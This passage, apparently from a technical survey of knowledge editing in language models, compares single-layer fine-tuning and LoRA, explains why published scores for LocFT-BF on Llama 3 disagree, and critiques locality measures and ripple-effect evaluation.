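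That estimate may overstate what a single layer can hold. Tan and colleagues trained weights spread over many layers, for at least 16,000 steps, which is far more than an edit normally gets. The weights in one layer may be harder to use. But Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to the same matrix in the same model with nearly perfect reliability, so the matrix can evidently hold the answers.

The decline that Ikram and colleagues measured could instead come from the training settings or from how they tested the answers. At 3,000 edits, where capacity is not in question, the reliability they measured for LocFT-BF was already about 30 points lower than what Yang and colleagues found. Making 10,000 edits also did little harm to the model's other abilities, as it scored 73.0 on GSM8K afterward.

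Changing one layer may still not be enough for material richer than short answers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tested training only an adapter on one layer's down-projection, using three specialist collections. The researchers chose the best combination of layer and learning rate after trying six layers and three rates on one collection. The model learned from all three collections, but less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Restricting changes to one location also hurt performance in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced generalisation much more than reliability. The restriction seems to affect how well a model can apply a fact in other wordings more than how many answers it can store.

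### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change and can apply to every layer. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times m$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, where the rank $r$ is small. For the down-projection in Llama 3, which is $4{,}096 \times 14{,}336$, a rank of 8 leaves about 147,000 numbers to train instead of 59 million.

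A low-rank update can still interfere with other facts. The single-edit update in the linear memory has rank 1, yet it changes the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one. Rank limits how many independent input directions the change can respond to, but not how large the change is or whether other facts use those directions.

AdaLoRA divides a fixed total rank among the matrices, giving more to those that seem to matter most. MELO keeps many small low-rank blocks and switches on the ones whose stored edits resemble the current question. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes a similar system. Separate blocks can keep edits from interfering with one another, but success then depends on choosing the right block, just as external memories that store edits as text depend on retrieving the right edit.

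In Ikram and colleagues' test, ordinary LoRA preserved Llama 3's arithmetic but learned few edits. After 3,000 ZsRE edits made together, the model scored 71.0 on GSM8K, and the edits' reliability was 9.1% with context and 18.7% without.

Experiments disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning.

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-Base on a series of language tasks. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%.
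- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new knowledge to the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and compared the methods when they had learned equally much. On MMLU, the model forgot 21.4% with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On medical questions it forgot 46.5% and 50.4%.
- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found more forgetting with LoRA when teaching clinical guidelines. LoRA lost 6.0 points on unrelated tests in one comparison, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data. LoRA also learned less.

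The second comparison is the most useful for editing because it removes an advantage that LoRA gets from learning less. It suggests that a low rank alone offers little protection against forgetting, at least for adapters on the attention matrices, the only ones tested. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding a curvature-weighted penalty on the adapter's weights reduced forgetting by about four points.

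Of these experiments, the one by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, is the closest to a stream of edits. They taught 1,000 facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Even at the best settings they found for each method, the score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. Either loss would make the model useless for most purposes.

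Lin and colleagues' own method reduced the loss to 11%. It replaces the MLP in one layer with a table of a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. For each batch, training changes only the 500 slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Changing every slot that the batch reads caused more forgetting, so it matters which slots are changed, as well as that the slots are separate. The method can't be applied directly to an ordinary model such as Llama 3, because Lin and colleagues built the memory layer into their model before pretraining.

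## How preservation is measured and why published scores disagree

Three groups have each made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with LocFT-BF, which trains one matrix in repeated passes over all the edits. Their scores differ enough to be mistaken for the results of different methods.

| LocFT-BF | Yang and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Ikram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99.7 | 99.8 | 61.1 with question-answering context, 10.9 without |
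| Generalisation | 33.2 | 55.8 | 41.6 with context, 13.3 without |
| Neighbouring facts | not reported | 1.87 | 44.6 |
| Capability, before and after | 57.3 → 57.1 | 62.1 → 41.9 | MMLU 69.5 → 69.4, GSM8K 73.5 → 74.0 |

Jeong and colleagues ran Yang and colleagues' released code with the published settings, making 25 passes in batches of 100. Ikram and colleagues took the code and settings for their baselines from EasyEdit, an open-source editing library. The choice of edits can't explain the gaps, because a random sample of 3,000 edits has a standard error of less than one point. Differences in how the groups tested the models, and probably one detail of training, explain most of the disagreement about reliability and neighbouring facts, but the disagreement about capability remains unexplained.

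### Teacher forcing and free writing

Most editing papers score answers with teacher forcing. The test gives the model the prompt and the correct earlier tokens of the answer, and checks whether its top prediction is the next correct token. For an answer of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big\{\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\big\}.$$

Supplying the earlier tokens of the new answer during a test can give credit for an edit the model hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues use the example of changing Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If each word is one token, a model that hasn't learned the edit gets the first token wrong, predicting "Illinois". The test then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model correctly predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". It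 scores 75%, although it would still write the old answer if it generated every token itself.

The effect is large on ZsRE, where 77.1% of the new answers in Jeong and colleagues' sample have more than one token. In Ikram and colleagues' tests, the unedited Llama 3 scored 25.7% on the new ZsRE answers with teacher forcing, but only 2.9% when it wrote its own answers from the questions alone. On CounterFact, where only 1.3% of the new answers have more than one token, the same model scored 0.9% even with teacher forcing.

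The alternative is to let the model write its own answer. WILD, a protocol from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), does this and uses another language model to grade the result. In Ikram and colleagues' version, the edited model writes up to 40 tokens, stopping early at a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o mini then compares the text with the expected answer. It accepts differences in capitalisation and answers in full sentences, but rejects contradictions, missing parts and repetition.

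They tested the same edited models both ways. The table gives their CounterFact reliability scores.

| Method | Teacher forcing | Writing, with context | Writing, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.7 | 61.1 | 10.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.7 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| LoRA | 93.8 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3 | 74.9 | 50.5 |
| CrispEdit | 99.8 | 79.4 | 38.4 |

Plain fine-tuning and CrispEdit, which filters out weight changes in sensitive directions, score almost the same with teacher forcing but far apart when the model writes freely. AlphaEdit scores lowest of the three with teacher forcing and highest on bare prompts.

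Yang and colleagues also used WILD, so a lenient test doesn't explain their 99.7%. Jeong and colleagues used teacher forcing for their main results, then had the model write answers to 500 of the edits. They cut each answer at the first full stop or line break and required an exact match, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. LocFT-BF scored 99.8% on this test.

### Why one model scored 99.7% and 10.9%

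If a model gets every token of an answer right under teacher forcing, it will also write that answer on its own when it always picks its most probable token, because its earlier tokens will match the correct ones. In Ikram and colleagues' test, LocFT-BF got 99.7% of the tokens right, and nearly every CounterFact answer is a single token. If both tests used the same bare prompts, the model must have started almost every written answer correctly. The grader still rejected 89% of the written answers, probably because of what the model wrote next.

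A likely cause is a missing end marker. Editing code usually leaves it out of the training answers, and the model then tends to add irrelevant or wrong text after a correct answer. Yang and colleagues added the marker to every training answer for this reason. Ikram and colleagues don't mention adding it to the baselines they took from EasyEdit. The near-perfect exact-match score in Jeong and colleagues' check also fits this explanation, since the model they trained with the original code evidently did stop after its answers.

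The explanation is still an inference. In two sample outputs that Ikram and colleagues print, LocFT-BF stops normally and plain fine-tuning does not. A direct test would train LocFT-BF with and without the marker and grade both models the same way.

The question-answering context probably raised the score from 10.9% to 61.1% because its added instruction encourages short answers. But the context's wording also differs from the training prompt, so some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the edits didn't carry over to the new wording.

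When a test penalises repetition, its score depends on both whether the model learned the fact and whether it learned to stop, so a developer can't tell from a low score alone which of the two to fix. Penalising repetition is still reasonable, because a model that repeats itself is a poor product.

The generalisation scores are harder to reconcile. Jeong and colleagues measured 53.0% on rephrased prompts in their writing test. Switching training libraries greatly changed Yang and colleagues' own score, but Jeong and colleagues used the original code, so a library switch can't explain their result. Neither paper describes its prompts and grading in enough detail to explain the gap between the two papers' scores.

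### Two scores for the same neighbours

Jeong and colleagues' locality score of 1.87 and Ikram and colleagues' 44.6 measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Jeong and colleagues count how often the edited model's top prediction matches the original model's, so the unedited model scores 100. Ikram and colleagues follow CounterFact's lenient scoring, which only requires the model to give the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new one. On that test, the unedited Llama 3 scored 89.4.

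Suppose an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow and changes the model's answer for the Turkish Historical Society as follows.

| Location of the society | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Istanbul | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Izmir | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Glasgow | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The society passes the lenient test because the model still ranks Ankara above Glasgow, but fails the stricter one because the top answer is now Istanbul. Such cases were common in Jeong and colleagues' analysis of a closely related loss, where most changed predictions didn't switch to the edit's new answer. On ZsRE, about 49% of predictions changed, but only 0.09% switched to a token from the new answer.

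LocFT-BF therefore badly damages neighbouring facts by both measures. Its score of 44.6 on the lenient test is worse than chance, because choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50.

### Staying correct and staying the same

Some locality tests check whether an answer is correct rather than whether it matches the original model's answer. Ikram and colleagues' scores on ZsRE and WikiBigEdit appear to measure correctness, since the unedited model scores well below 100. The next table compares these scores with Jeong and colleagues' scores for LocFT-BF, again after 3,000 edits to Llama 3.

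| Test set | Correct answers, before and after | Predictions that match the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 37.8 → 34.5 | 51.2 |
| WikiBigEdit | 32.8 → 42.8 | 35.2 |

In one training run on WikiBigEdit, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions rose by ten points, and in another, nearly two-thirds of its predictions changed. The two measures can easily diverge within a single run too, because correcting a wrong answer raises accuracy but lowers locality.

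A developer may welcome higher accuracy after an edit, but accuracy is a poor measure of how much the edit changed the model's other knowledge, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

The choice of test questions also affects the score. With the same method and the same measure of agreement, locality was 1.87 on CounterFact, 35.2 on WikiBigEdit and 51.2 on ZsRE. CounterFact's questions are much closer to the edits than ZsRE's. A single locality score therefore means little unless the paper also reports how close the test questions are to the edits.

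### Capability can hold while locality collapses

Yang and colleagues replaced locality with capability because they consider capability a more direct and rigorous test of side effects. However, capability can miss damage to facts that neighbour the edited ones. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and three edits wrongly change its answers to all 30 neighbouring facts. If two of those facts appear in the benchmark, capability falls from 60.0% to 59.8%, while locality on the neighbours falls to zero.

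Jeong and colleagues observed this with LocFT-BF. Its capability score was 62.11 before the ZsRE edits and 62.10 after, although almost half of its predictions on the locality questions had changed. After the WikiBigEdit edits, capability was 61.8 and locality 35.2.

On CounterFact, Yang and colleagues found that capability fell by 0.1 points, while Jeong and colleagues found a fall of 20.2 points on the same five benchmarks. Their scores for the unedited model also differ by almost five points, so they must have run or scored some of the benchmarks differently. But a difference in scoring alone should also have affected the ZsRE results, where both groups found almost no loss.

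Ikram and colleagues' results support the smaller fall, at least for MMLU and GSM8K, the two benchmarks all three groups used. If those two also held steady in Jeong and colleagues' run, the other three benchmarks must have fallen by an average of 34 points. Jeong and colleagues publish only the average, so readers can't check this. The edits may have changed how the model responds to certain prompts, as short answers did in the MixSD experiments, and only some versions of the benchmarks may have exposed the change. Running all three groups' benchmarks on one saved model would show whether the difference comes from training or testing.

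### A study of the locality measures

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues criticise measures that rely on a fixed reference answer, partly because that answer often differs from the one the model gave before editing. They had the unedited Llama 3 answer 2,000 ZsRE locality questions, and a second language model rated only about 33% of the answers as agreeing with the dataset's.

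Even when the model knows an answer, it may phrase it differently from the reference answer. For example, "MIT" would fail a test that requires "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On questions where the model and the dataset agreed, the model's predictions matched the whole reference answer only 0.5% of the time.

Teacher forcing has the opposite fault, because it gives credit for predicting common word patterns regardless of the question. The unedited model got 40.6% of tokens right on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it didn't. With scores this close for known and unknown facts, teacher forcing can't reliably detect when a model loses a fact.

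Their last objection is that a yes-or-no test discards the size of the change. They propose comparing the two models' predictions for the first token after the question, with no reference answer. One measure is the KL divergence. The other is the overlap between the two models' $k$ most probable tokens:

$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of those tokens. In the Turkish Historical Society example, the KL divergence is 0.26. The overlap is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 3$, because the same three cities stay on top in a different order.

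To compare the measures, they used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 at once and varied $\lambda$, the weight on preserving other knowledge. These are the CounterFact results.

| Weight on preservation | Whole reference answer matched | Old answer beats new | KL divergence | Same top token | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
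| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

With the usual setting, the lenient score fell by less than two points after editing, although the top token changed for almost a quarter of the questions. Whole-answer matches even became slightly more common.

Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on CounterFact and ZsRE, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.10 for the older locality measures and 0.82 for the new ones. On ZsRE, a method called AdaEdit had the best token accuracy on unrelated questions, at 48.0%, but kept the original top token for only 13.8% of them.

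### How far to trust the new measures

The comparison's design somewhat favours the new measures. It uses the strength of MEMIT's preservation term as a proxy for true locality. Because that term limits changes inside the network, a measure of changes in output is likely to track it more closely than a measure of correct answers. Liu and colleagues accept that the strength of the term doesn't determine locality by itself.

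The lenient test is still somewhat useful. In the MEMIT experiment, its ranking of the settings correlated with the size of the internal changes (tau = 0.87), but its scores spanned less than three points. The scores fall clearly when damage is severe, as when LocFT-BF halved the score on neighbouring facts.

Comparing only the first token can also make a change in style look like lost knowledge. An unedited chat model may begin its reply to a ZsRE question with a phrase such as "The answer is". After thousands of edits that train it to answer immediately, its first token may change even though it still gives the right answer. This could partly explain why MEMIT at its usual setting kept the top token for 43.6% of ZsRE questions but 76.8% of CounterFact prompts, which are unfinished sentences that the answer continues. In the same experiment, token accuracy on ZsRE rose from 38.5% to 43.4%,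 which also suggests a change in style.

First-token measures are therefore best for detecting that something has changed. To find out whether the model has lost a fact, researchers still have to let it write an answer and compare the meaning with what it wrote before the edit. None of the three groups that tested LocFT-BF reports doing this. Jeong and colleagues left locality out of their writing check because scoring against reference answers would have measured something different.

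### Facts that ought to change

All these measures depend on first deciding which answers should stay fixed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) studies facts that should change as a consequence of an edit. For example, a model edited to answer that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also answer that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, uses about 5,000 edits to test both these consequences and facts that should stay the same.

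Their six criteria can be applied to the edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister and to similar edits.

| Criterion | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which office does Boris Johnson hold? | Changes to prime minister |
| Composition through the new answer | Which constituency does the UK's prime minister represent? | Changes to Uxbridge |
| Composition through the subject | Who is prime minister of the country whose capital is London? | Changes to Boris Johnson |
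| Another name for the subject | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Changes to Boris Johnson |
| Preservation | After an edit adds a sibling, who are the person's other siblings? | Stays the same |
| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the UK? | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues found that MEND, ROME and MEMIT often failed to make these changes consistently. A baseline that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged did best. With the fact in the prompt, the model could often infer its consequences. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* attributes the editing methods' failures to edits spreading between facts with similar gradients, whether or not one fact follows from the other.

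A constraint that protects everything except the edited prompt can make this worse. Suppose the original model gives "Maidenhead" a probability of 0.9 and "Uxbridge" 0.01 as the prime minister's constituency. If the edit correctly changes these to 0.05 and 0.9, an output penalty on that question is about 2.6. The penalty would be the same if the 0.9 had gone to a wrong answer that was originally just as improbable. A locality test also counts correct changes as errors, so a perfect editor scores 80% if the edit should change the answers to two of the test's ten questions.

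Random protected questions seldom have answers that the edit should change, because few of them relate to it. They also do little to protect nearby facts, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommended harder ones. But the closer a protected question is to the edit, the more likely it is that its answer should change. Someone has to sort the nearby questions before using them, because automatic selection by similarity doesn't separate the answers that should change from those that should stay the same.

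Some questions about invented edits have no right answer. If an edit places Gazi University in Glasgow, its country should presumably change to the United Kingdom and its founding date should stay the same. Whether its students are still mostly Turkish depends on whether the university moved or was always in Scotland, and the edit doesn't specify which. Such questions are best left out of both the penalty and the test.

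Protecting a model's other answers doesn't always stop it from drawing inferences from an edited fact. OVERTONE raised both locality and portability in Llama 2 by reducing overfitting, not by holding particular answers fixed. KLOD does hold the original predictions fixed around the edited prompt, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test inferences from the edited facts, so it is unknown whether its penalties block them.
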